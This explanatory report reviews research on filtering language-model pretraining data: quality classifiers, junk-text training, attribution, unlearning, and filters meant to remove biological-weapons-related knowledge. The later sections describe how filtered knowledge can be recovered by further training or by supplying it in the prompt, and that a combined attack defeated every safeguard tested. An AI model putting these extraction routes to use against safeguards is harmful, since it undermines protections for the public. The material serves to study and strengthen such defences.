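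One more experiment tests whether the score measures quality in a stronger sense. Suppose one set of text is clean and another is dirty. If training on clean text makes learning easier, a model trained on it should predict the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text:

$$L(\text{trained on clean, tested on dirty}) \le L(\text{trained on dirty, tested on dirty})$$

Nait Saada and colleagues made dirty text by shuffling the tokens in some documents. As expected, models trained on text with fewer shuffled documents usually made better predictions, even on text with more shuffled documents. With scores from the OpenOrca filter, higher-scoring text was not consistently better for training. By the same measure, text from the middle of the score range was better training material than either the lowest 30% or the top 5%. They suggest that the middle may be more varied, and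 they recommend using a reference set to remove bad text at scale instead of searching for a tiny perfect subset.

### What educational filters gain and lose

FineWeb's educational subset was selected by a classifier that imitates a language model's ratings instead of learning from a reference set. According to Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, models trained on the subset matched models trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered English text while using a tenth as many tokens.

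The FineWeb team reported that raising the subset's threshold above 3 improved scores on knowledge and reasoning tests but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene, and PIQA tests knowledge of practical tasks with ordinary objects. Educational pages probably contain less text on these subjects than forums, product reviews and personal blogs do.

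Longpre and colleagues' results fit this pattern, though less clearly. Their common-sense category, which consists of PIQA and two other datasets, gained 4.7% at the mildest quality threshold and only 2.0% at the strictest, but it never fell below the unfiltered baseline. Their filter selected text resembling Wikipedia and books, and even its strictest setting kept 46% of C4, whereas FineWeb's educational subset keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb.

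Nait Saada and colleagues found no reference set that gave the best results on every test, though they reported that their test scores were noisy. Filters built from KnowledgePile favoured text suited to knowledge tests such as ARC, and OpenOrca helped most on MMLU in a fine-tuning comparison. A developer who checks a filter mainly on ARC and MMLU will therefore tend to choose one that selects exam-like text, and may not notice a loss in everyday language. Such a loss might appear in queer slang, where earlier work found that sentences with low quality scores were harder for a model to predict.

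### Do quality filters carry over between languages?

Many languages have too little well-edited text to train their own quality classifier. Turki and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on other languages could be used instead. They used a multilingual model to represent each page as a vector, with similar vectors for texts that have similar meanings, whatever their language. Then they trained small classifiers on these vectors and used each one to filter web text in a single language. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens of the filtered text. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the tests.

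| Test | No filter | Filter for one language | Multilingual filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, average of 13 tests | 40.24 | 41.90 | 42.36 |
| Chinese, XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 35.46 | 40.72 | 41.89 |
| Chinese, AGIEval (exam questions) | 36.18 | 36.44 | 34.57 |
| Spanish, average of 7 tests | 36.35 | 37.53 | 38.55 |
| Spanish, HellaSwag | 50.06 | 52.63 | 53.10 |
| Spanish, XNLI | 46.18 | 45.38 | 47.83 |

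Filtering helped on average in both Chinese and Spanish, and HellaSwag scores did not fall in Spanish as they did under the stricter English educational filters. But the multilingual filter made the Chinese model worse at one set of exam questions, and the single-language filter made the Spanish model slightly worse at XNLI.

The multilingual filter's lead over the single-language filter may come from its larger reference set rather than from the extra languages. Turki and colleagues added conversations, Wikipedia-based answers and synthetic text to that set, while the single-language filter used the original one. Both reference sets also contain a multilingual version of MMLU and a regional exam set called Include. The tests use versions of these too, so the filters select text that resembles some of the tests, as the ARC-Easy filter of Nait Saada and colleagues did.

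The French experiment is a stronger test of transfer. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages in nearly the same order as a French classifier (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order). The model trained on the French text it selected had higher average accuracy than the model trained on the French classifier's selection. A classifier trained on Romance languages other than French agreed less with the French classifier (0.71). Turki and colleagues suggest that it learned patterns specific to Spanish or Italian grammar. However, it was also trained on a larger reference set than the Nordic and French classifiers, which used the original one, and this difference could explain the gap.

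Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the classifiers recognise informative writing or only its formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer text. A classifier that relied on formatting could transfer from English just as easily, but it would discard good writing in languages whose websites are laid out differently. The Nordic result makes transfer from English plausible, but English has far more reference text than the Nordic languages, and that text may reflect the interests of English-speaking readers.

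### Training on the kind of text filters discard

In these experiments, poor text is part of pretraining from the start. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead further trained four finished models on short, popular posts from Twitter (now X). Three were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the fourth was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The study used two definitions of junk. The first was based on engagement and ignored a post's content. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these responses. The second was based on quality. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims, and thoughtful or informative posts. Its labels agreed with human annotators' labels 76% of the time. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, and the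 models trained on it for three passes. All the models then received the same fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions so that they would still answer questions properly.

The table shows results for the engagement definition, with the control score first and the junk score second. ARC-Challenge is the harder ARC set, and the models had to reason step by step before answering. RULER tests whether a model can find information in a long text. AdvBench measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

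| Model | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 |

Every score got worse, but Llama 3 lost two to four times as much as the other models on the reasoning test, and most of the detailed analysis uses Llama 3. The reported rise in "dark" personality traits is less consistent. Llama 3's psychopathy score was 39.7 after training on control posts and 75.7 after training on junk, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.3 and 1.1.

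The control posts are the opposite extreme from the junk, so comparing the two exaggerates the harm of junk relative to ordinary posts. Xing and colleagues therefore also trained Llama 3 on randomly chosen posts and on C4, using the same number of tokens each time.

| Llama 3 trained further on | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
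| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on junk left the model 9.6 points lower on the reasoning test and 5.4 points lower on RULER than training on random posts did. Against the control, the gaps were 14.9 and 18.7 points. Most of the damage to long-text skills thus came from training on ordinary tweets, which are nearly all short. Even training on C4 made the model worse at reasoning and more willing to go along with harmful requests, so some of the decline comes from any further training of this kind.

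The quality definition is closer to what a quality filter measures, and it did much less harm. On the reasoning test, junk lowered Llama 3's score from 76.6 to 67.7, but the three Qwen models lost only 0.3 to 2.6 points. When control posts made up 20% of the mixture, Llama 3's score recovered fully, to 77.6. Choosing posts by popularity alone lowered Llama 3's reasoning score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for choosing by length alone. A quality classifier reads only the text, so it can't measure a post's popularity and might keep some of the posts that did the most damage.

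In one analysis, 75% of the junk-trained model's wrong answers contained no reasoning, compared with 30% of those from a model trained on posts chosen only for being short.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair Llama 3. Fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, worked better than further training on C4 or on the control posts. The best repaired models were still worse than the original, by 17.3 points on the reasoning test (20.0 before the repair), 9 points on RULER, which tests long-text ability (22.9 before), and 17.4 points on AdvBench (27.4 before). The repair therefore recovered more than half of the long-text loss but little of the reasoning loss. Training on the control posts had also lowered the reasoning score by about 5 points, so that much of the remaining gap may not be specific to the junk.

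Six rounds of feedback from GPT-4o-mini on the damaged model's answers reduced skipped reasoning to about the original level without further training. The model's feedback on its own answers did not help and led to more errors. The damaged model could therefore still follow a line of reasoning when a stronger model pointed out what was missing, although the stronger model's feedback also supplied facts and logic.

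The damage was smaller when each training step changed the model less. With steps a tenth of the usual size, junk lowered RULER from 91.9 to 87.6 instead of from 89.7 to 71.0. The model also saw the junk after pretraining, with no later text to dilute it, whereas a pretraining filter acts on pages scattered through trillions of tokens. The damage is therefore better evidence for screening the text used to update a finished model than for filtering a whole pretraining corpus. For pretraining, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models can benefit from low-quality text if they are trained enough.

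## Can the losses be predicted by examining the discarded text?

The losses can be predicted only in part. Someone who reads the discarded text can usually name some abilities that are at risk, but whether a model loses them also depends on what it can learn from the remaining text. Researchers have checked such predictions by removing whole sources or single grammatical constructions, and by estimating mathematically which documents support a skill. The predictions failed often enough that they can't replace training models with and without the discarded text.

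### Removing one source at a time

The simplest prediction is that removing text on a subject makes a model worse at that subject, so a model trained without medical papers should do worse on medical questions. Longpre and colleagues tested this on question answering with the nine models from their toxicity recognition test, each trained without one group of the Pile's sources. The table shows the percentage change in scores relative to the model trained on the whole Pile. The average includes subjects not shown in the table.

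| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Wikipedia questions | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1% | −0.8 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.5 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −4.4 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| OpenWebText | 7% | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Legal | 9% | −2.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
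| Academic | 13% | −0.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| PubMed (medical research) | 15% | −0.3 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −5.9 | −1.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.5 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −5.8 | −0.1 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −8.0 | −4.8 |

The subject of the removed text correctly indicated the loss for PubMed. Removing PubMed lowered biomedical scores by 5.8%, and no other removal except that of Common Crawl changed them by more than 1.2%. Subject was a poor guide for academic text, because removing the academic sources raised academic scores by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Scores on Wikipedia questions also fell less without Wikipedia than without books or legal texts.

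The 2.2% gain is probably due to chance, since removing the small group of social sources raised the same scores by 3.5%. A safer conclusion is that the model didn't need the academic sources, which are advanced journals, to answer questions taken mostly from school science exams and textbooks.

All nine models scored lower on common sense than the full model, even the one that had lost only the social sources. A lucky run of the full model is a simpler explanation than some reason why computer code would teach common sense. Longpre and colleagues similarly could not predict the effects of quality filters from features of the text.

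### Why a skill can survive a filter

Longpre and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl, OpenWebText and books cover so many subjects that plenty of academic information remains when the academic sources are removed. With this kind of redundancy, a model keeps a skill because the remaining text also teaches it.

Removing one source at a time can't measure how redundant the sources are. In an invented example, a model learns school science from web pages and textbooks. It scores 80 with both, 79 with only one, and 60 with neither. The two separate losses add up to 2 points, but removing both sources lowers the score by 20.

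Adding the losses from separate removals can also overstate the total damage. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* that solving mathematics problems requires a system of interdependent ideas, which could collapse if one component is missing. Removing either of two such components would then do as much damage as removing both, so adding the two losses would count the same damage twice.

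Most filters remove one kind of text from every source. The model trained without PubMed could still learn medicine from web pages, but a filter for medical text would remove those pages too. Training runs that remove one source therefore probably understate how much capability a model would lose if a filter removed a whole subject.

### Removing a grammatical construction

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because researchers can identify and remove every sentence that contains a given construction. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues wrote 15 such filters for a corpus of about 3 million sentences from English Wikipedia (*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, 2024). One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "a sketch of lights". They then tested whether the trained model gave a higher probability to "A sketch of lights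 doesn't appear" than to the same sentence with "don't". The model could still get this right by learning from other sentences that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, and that a phrase like "of lights" doesn't change which noun is the main one.

The filters removed between about 0.01% and 18.5% of the sentences. Patil and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than miss examples. They also cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences so that all the models trained on the same number. They trained five transformers and five LSTMs on each of the 16 corpora, for a total of 160 models with about 67 million parameters each. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the LSTM is an older design. Filtering had little effect on grammatical judgements for either design, although the transformers were better at predicting text in general.

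This is good evidence that a model can learn a rule without examples of the exact case in the test, but it is weaker evidence about rare skills. Verbs agree with subjects in so many English sentences that the remaining text still contains many examples of the rule. A model has far fewer chances to learn a fact that appears on only a few pages.

The models also did poorly on some of the rarest constructions even without filtering. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained new unfiltered transformers on the same corpus with the same settings. On questions such as "Should I ever join?", which test whether "ever" is in the right place, their models chose the correct sentence only 31% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", they were right 55% of the time. Each filter removed only about 0.01% of the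 sentences. A filter can't remove an ability that the unfiltered model doesn't have, so a small loss on such a test doesn't show that a model would keep the skill after filtering.

Linguists who study how people acquire language distinguish direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain a construction, from indirect evidence, meaning other sentences from which a learner has to infer it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) applies this distinction to language models. Dai and colleagues cite it for the finding that models generalise only weakly from indirect evidence, so researchers don't agree on how far Patil and colleagues' result extends.

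### Estimating influence without retraining

The filtering experiment did not show which of the remaining sentences had taught the model the construction. Training-data attribution methods estimate this without retraining the model. A common version uses gradients. Researchers calculate how each parameter would have to change to reduce the model's error on a test question, and how training on a particular document would change the same parameters. The document gets a positive score for that question if the two sets of changes point in the same direction, and a negative score if they point in opposite directions.

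Dai and colleagues give the usual formula for how removing document *i* changes the test error *f*:

$$f(\text{without } i) - f(\text{with } i) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

*q* is the gradient of the test error, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the model's loss on the document, and *N* is the number of training documents. *H* is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the model's final parameters. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it, for example with EK-FAC.

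The formula applies to removing one document while keeping all the others. If a thousand pages teach the same fact, each may get a low score, even though a model trained without any of them would not learn the fact. Dai and colleagues list this failure to account for redundancy among the limitations of their method.

They scored every sentence in the Wikipedia corpus for each of the 15 constructions. They then excluded the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the others (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. For every construction and all five models they started from, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

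A keyword search would have picked the wrong sentences. Removing the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary best matched the test did less damage than removing the influential sentences. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the tested construction also did less damage, though Dai and colleagues could try this only for the five constructions that were common enough. For three of those five, most sentences with the construction stayed in the corpus and could still teach it. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", supported a test on sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". It has no clause like "who left Victoria", so a person labelling sentences for that construction would have passed over it.

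Dai and colleagues chose the influential sentences using some test pairs and measured the damage on others, but all the pairs came from the same templates, so some of the damage may be limited to those templates. The largest falls were generally on constructions the models already handled poorly. An exception was sentences where "only" permits a word such as "ever". The unfiltered models scored 82% on these, yet removing the influential sentences lowered the score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. A high test score therefore doesn't prove that a skill has broad support in the training text.

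The influence scores picked out important sentences, but Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't show the scores can predict the size of a loss. To measure the size, they had to train 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU hours.

### Which text supports social reasoning?

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used attribution on a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, also published its pretraining text, Dolma 3. The team considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over groups. The WebOrganizer classifier labeled each web page with one of 24 topics, such as literature, and one of 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forum, which gave 576 bins. The team sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, about 5.7 million in total, from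 1.26 billion different documents.

They then calculated each bin's average influence on four tests. SocialIQA asks about people's feelings and intentions in everyday situations. The other three were ARC-Challenge, MMLU's social-science questions, and MMLU's science and mathematics questions.

Social reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences depended on different kinds of text. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's influence scores had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three tests, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Technical documentation had the most positive influence on those three, while customer-support pages, FAQs and forums had the most positive influence on SocialIQA.

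The bin with the highest average influence on SocialIQA was literature in a customer-support format, 16 standard deviations above the mean of all bins. On the other three tests, its average influence was 1.9 to 7.3 standard deviations below the mean. Few people reading a sample of discarded text would have picked that bin as the most influential on SocialIQA. Its documents average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue and many first- and second-person words.

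A developer can't use this map to predict how much capability a filter would remove. The scores are averages per document, and the largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so removing a huge bin with a modest average might do more damage than removing a small bin with a high one. The team left code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia out of the bins because WebOrganizer's categories suit web pages. The map therefore can't show how much performance on the science tests depends on the sources that seem most relevant to them. All the results come from one model, and the project's website lists repeats on two other open models as in progress.

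### Making a model forget

Attribution finds associations, so Matlin and colleagues also tested its results with unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's interactive page, the team had OLMo 3 forget the 200 documents in each topic with the most influence on a test and, in a separate run, 1,000 random documents from the same topic. They repeated each run with three seeds. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost by forgetting the influential documents than the random ones, as a median over 72 comparisons.

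| Test | Extra loss of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Attribution clearly passed this check on only one of four tests, SocialIQA. The random runs used five times as many documents, which makes that result more impressive and the failures harder to interpret.

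Unlearning also differs from leaving text out of training. After a filter removes certain pages, a model can still learn the same material from others. Unlearning targets the material wherever the model learned it, so it may remove a skill that a model trained on the filtered data would still have learned.

Zhao and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 forget Wikipedia's mathematics pages. They stopped once it predicted those pages as badly as the original model predicted shuffled pieces of the same text. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on the mathematics pages and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics pages. A model that had never seen the mathematics pages would still know English, and some mathematics from other sources, so it should predict them much better than this model did.

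Zhao and colleagues describe history, psychology, law and linguistics as unaffected, but perplexity rose by 12% on history and 15% on psychology. Those increases are not far below the 21% increase on economics, which they count as a related subject.

Unlearning and retraining may also give different answers about which text matters. Zhao and colleagues report that forgetting programming languages strongly affected a model's understanding of ordinary text, but Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained without code and mathematics answered questions almost as well as one trained on the full corpus. The studies used different models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a developer who relied on the unlearning result might have kept a fifth of the corpus that made little difference to question answering in the retraining study. Retraining has also shown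 that attribution rankings can be weak. When Rosser and Lee deleted the fine-tuning examples that ranked highest for a habit and retrained the model, the habit usually remained.

### Reading first, then training

Reading the discarded text is still the easiest way to decide what to test. Dodge and colleagues found scientific, medical and legal writing among the documents that C4's word list had removed, so anyone using that list has three subjects to check. Attribution can suggest abilities and text types that a reader would miss, but it takes a lot of compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 GPU-hours for their whole study. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) warns that the results "don't amount to a simple recipe", such as adding literature to improve social reasoning.

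Training then shows which of the suspected losses are real. Someone reading the discarded text would have had equally good reason to worry about removing PubMed and about removing the Pile's academic sources, but only removing PubMed measurably hurt performance on the matching questions.

Predictions are more useful if the developer writes them down before training. If a developer runs 20 unrelated tests and counts any change larger than two standard deviations, about one test will change that much by chance. A drop in score is much less likely to be due to chance if the developer had already named that test because the discarded text was full of its subject. An unexpected drop needs a second training run before the developer attributes it to the filter.

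## How is a filter for dangerous knowledge tested?

A filter for dangerous knowledge is meant to keep a model from learning certain things, so a researcher has to check that the trained model lacks the target knowledge, that it lost little else, and that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to bring out. In the experiments published so far, filters removed much of the target knowledge and did little measurable damage to unrelated skills, but the models did worse on neighbouring subjects. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

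### A word list and a classifier

The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a research group that releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on harmless material close to the dangerous subject, such as general virology and laboratory technique. A model that does badly on them probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but the study did not measure that directly.

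The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a word list. To build the list, Llama 3.3 read 15,231 research papers on the target subjects and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked them a second time, which left 6,178 terms. This stage flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a classifier read the flagged documents, discarded those where it estimated a chance above about 1% that any part contained target content, and let the rest through. This threshold was deliberately cautious. With the threshold at 50%, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

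O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included academic papers, Wikipedia and instructions. All the models trained on the same number of tokens. In each of the two phases, the team tried filtering with the word list alone and with the word list plus the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two target columns cover knowledge the filter should remove, so lower is better there, and guessing gives 25.

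| Main phase | Final phase | Target, options shown | Target, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
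| Both stages | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

Because guessing already earns 25%, the useful figure is the share of the above-chance score that a filter removed:

$$K = \frac{A_{\text{unfiltered}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}{A_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25}$$

By this measure, the word list alone removed 42% of the target knowledge on the test that shows the answer options, and all of it on the test that hides them. Adding the classifier in the final phase changes these figures to 50% and 84%. A model that can see the options may find the right one by elimination, so the first test probably overstates what remains. The second is so hard that even the unfiltered model is only 11 points above chance, which leaves little room to detect remaining knowledge. The four filters are within 3 points of one another on each test. With about a thousand questions, a difference of 2 points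 could easily be chance, so the experiment can't rank them.

General ability barely changed after filtering. The largest fall was 1.8 points, on MMLU. The apparent 7-point gain on LAMBADA is unreliable, because the unfiltered model scored 47.1 in this comparison and 51.9 in another in the same study. The team did not train a comparison model on data with documents removed at random, but the general scores partly make up for this. Removing 8% of documents at random should hurt general ability about as much as target knowledge, so the steady general scores suggest that the loss of target knowledge did not come merely from having less data.

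The models were weak for their size because the team used only enough compute for the unfiltered one to score 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. On the harder version that shows the options, Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, scored 65%. A model like that has much more of this knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show what share of it the same filter would remove.

### Questions a model can answer by guesswork

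A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. When they gave three larger open models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing.

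The team removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as the test with options shown. The next table gives accuracy on each group. (The last column comes from a separate evaluation, so it differs slightly from the table above.)

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable | 868 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Word list in both phases | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
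| Word list, with classifier in the final phase | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models scored about 40% on the original test, but some of that score came from guesswork, so it would have overstated how much knowledge had survived. Filtering also lowered scores on the guessable questions by 17 to 24 points, which means those questions depended partly on knowledge. Spotting the most plausible option seems to take some familiarity with the subject. Removing these questions therefore probably discarded some real evidence.

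The other rebuilt test hides the options. The model receives only the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers. They average over the answer's tokens so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid \text{question}, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

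To check that the filtered models lacked knowledge and not just practice with exam questions, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. They first removed any documents that the word list flagged. The unfiltered model gained 2.1 points on the target test and the filtered model gained 2.0, so the gap of nearly 10 points remained.

One experiment suggests that models could still guess some answers on the rebuilt tests. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to include false facts, then added the altered papers to the final training phase. They expected target scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The models couldn't have learned correct answers from false text, so the team suspects that they learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

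### Absent or only hidden?

A low score can mean that a model never learned something, or that it learned it and no longer shows it. As with toxicity, safeguards that developers add after pretraining often have the second effect. Test scores can't separate the two cases, but further training can. Someone who once spoke fluent French relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, even if both would fail the same exam now. Similarly, a model with hidden knowledge needs little further training to show it again, less than a model that has to learn it for the first time.

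The amount of further training needed is therefore a measurement in its own right. If *L*(*n*) is a model's loss on text from the target subject after *n* tokens of further training, its recovery cost is the smallest *n* at which it predicts that text as well as the unfiltered model does:

$$R = \min\{\, n : L_{\text{filtered}}(n) \le L_{\text{unfiltered}}(0) \,\}$$

Researchers can define recovery by a test score instead of a loss, as *Deep Ignorance* does. Its filtered models withstood further training on up to about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still a modest amount, about 0.05% of the text the models had trained on. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, but they have not studied how hard. Any such figure is an upper limit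 on the training needed, since a more efficient method might need less.

In one study, the clearest evidence came from training the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. This text can't teach the target subject, so a model that improves on questions about that subject must already have had the knowledge. An unfiltered model with a safeguard added after pretraining soon regained its earlier scores on those questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

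*DETER*, by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, gives a case in which test scores alone would overstate how much knowledge was removed. They filtered medical documents out of the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters, then applied unlearning to copies of the filtered models. At the largest size, the filter alone raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, and the filter plus unlearning raised it by 4.69. But the unlearned model needed only about 1.5 times as much further training as the filtered one to match the unfiltered model on medical papers, so most of the extra loss came from hiding medical knowledge rather than removing it.

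A different use of the discarded text worked much better. At every fiftieth step of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi added a step that made the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, recovery then took 20 times as many tokens as with the filter alone, but this was still only 2.09 million tokens, equal to 0.01% of the pretraining text.

With the filter alone, the model recovered after about 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of a novel, which seems to contradict the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. But the studies tested recovery differently. *Deep Ignorance* counted correct answers, whereas *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model learns how such papers are phrased. Glarou and Jaggi's figures fit this explanation. When their filtered model with 521 million parameters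 had caught up on medical papers, its loss on answers to medical questions was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's. That gap had been 1.37 before the further training, so the model had learned the style but not the answers. The number of tokens needed for recovery means little unless the researcher also states what counted as recovery.

### When the prompt contains the answer

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but easy with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for much of what the filter had removed, at least for information that is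 easy to find.

One of the safeguards added after pretraining scrambles a model's internal activations on the target subject, and it did impair the model's use of the abstract. The combination of this safeguard and a filter held up better than either alone against several kinds of attempts to extract the knowledge. No combination withstood an attack that both trained the model further and put the abstract in the prompt.

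O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can search for the information can also read it without a model's help. They also see a use for the result, since a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers and give everyone else the same model without the database.

### Removing passages instead of documents

Anthropic also tested document filtering in a 2025 experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Its researchers trained a classifier to find documents with undesired content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, cites this experiment and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering whole documents suppresses undesired capabilities effectively and durably. O'Brien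 and colleagues found that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text when only one sentence is the problem. In one web page from Rathi and Radford's data, for example, a grower praises hydroponic farming and mentions food poisoning once. But models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, which trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

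Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, in two ways. The first, loss masking, leaves the page intact but takes the flagged tokens out of the training loss. With *m*ᵢ equal to 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i} m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The flagged tokens still serve as context for later ones, so the model may learn something about them. The second method, removal, also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. This keeps the flagged text out of the model's input but makes the rest of the page less coherent.

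The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. They instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a nearby subject. They trained on FineWeb's educational subset because it contains enough medical text.

The researchers needed a label for every token, which people could hardly supply by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into thousands of separate features, and had language models describe the features and pick out about 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. They then used these labels to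 train a classifier that needs less compute. It reads text in both directions, because the words on either side can show whether "virus" refers to illness or to computers. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 against the labels, which themselves contain errors.

### What token filtering removed

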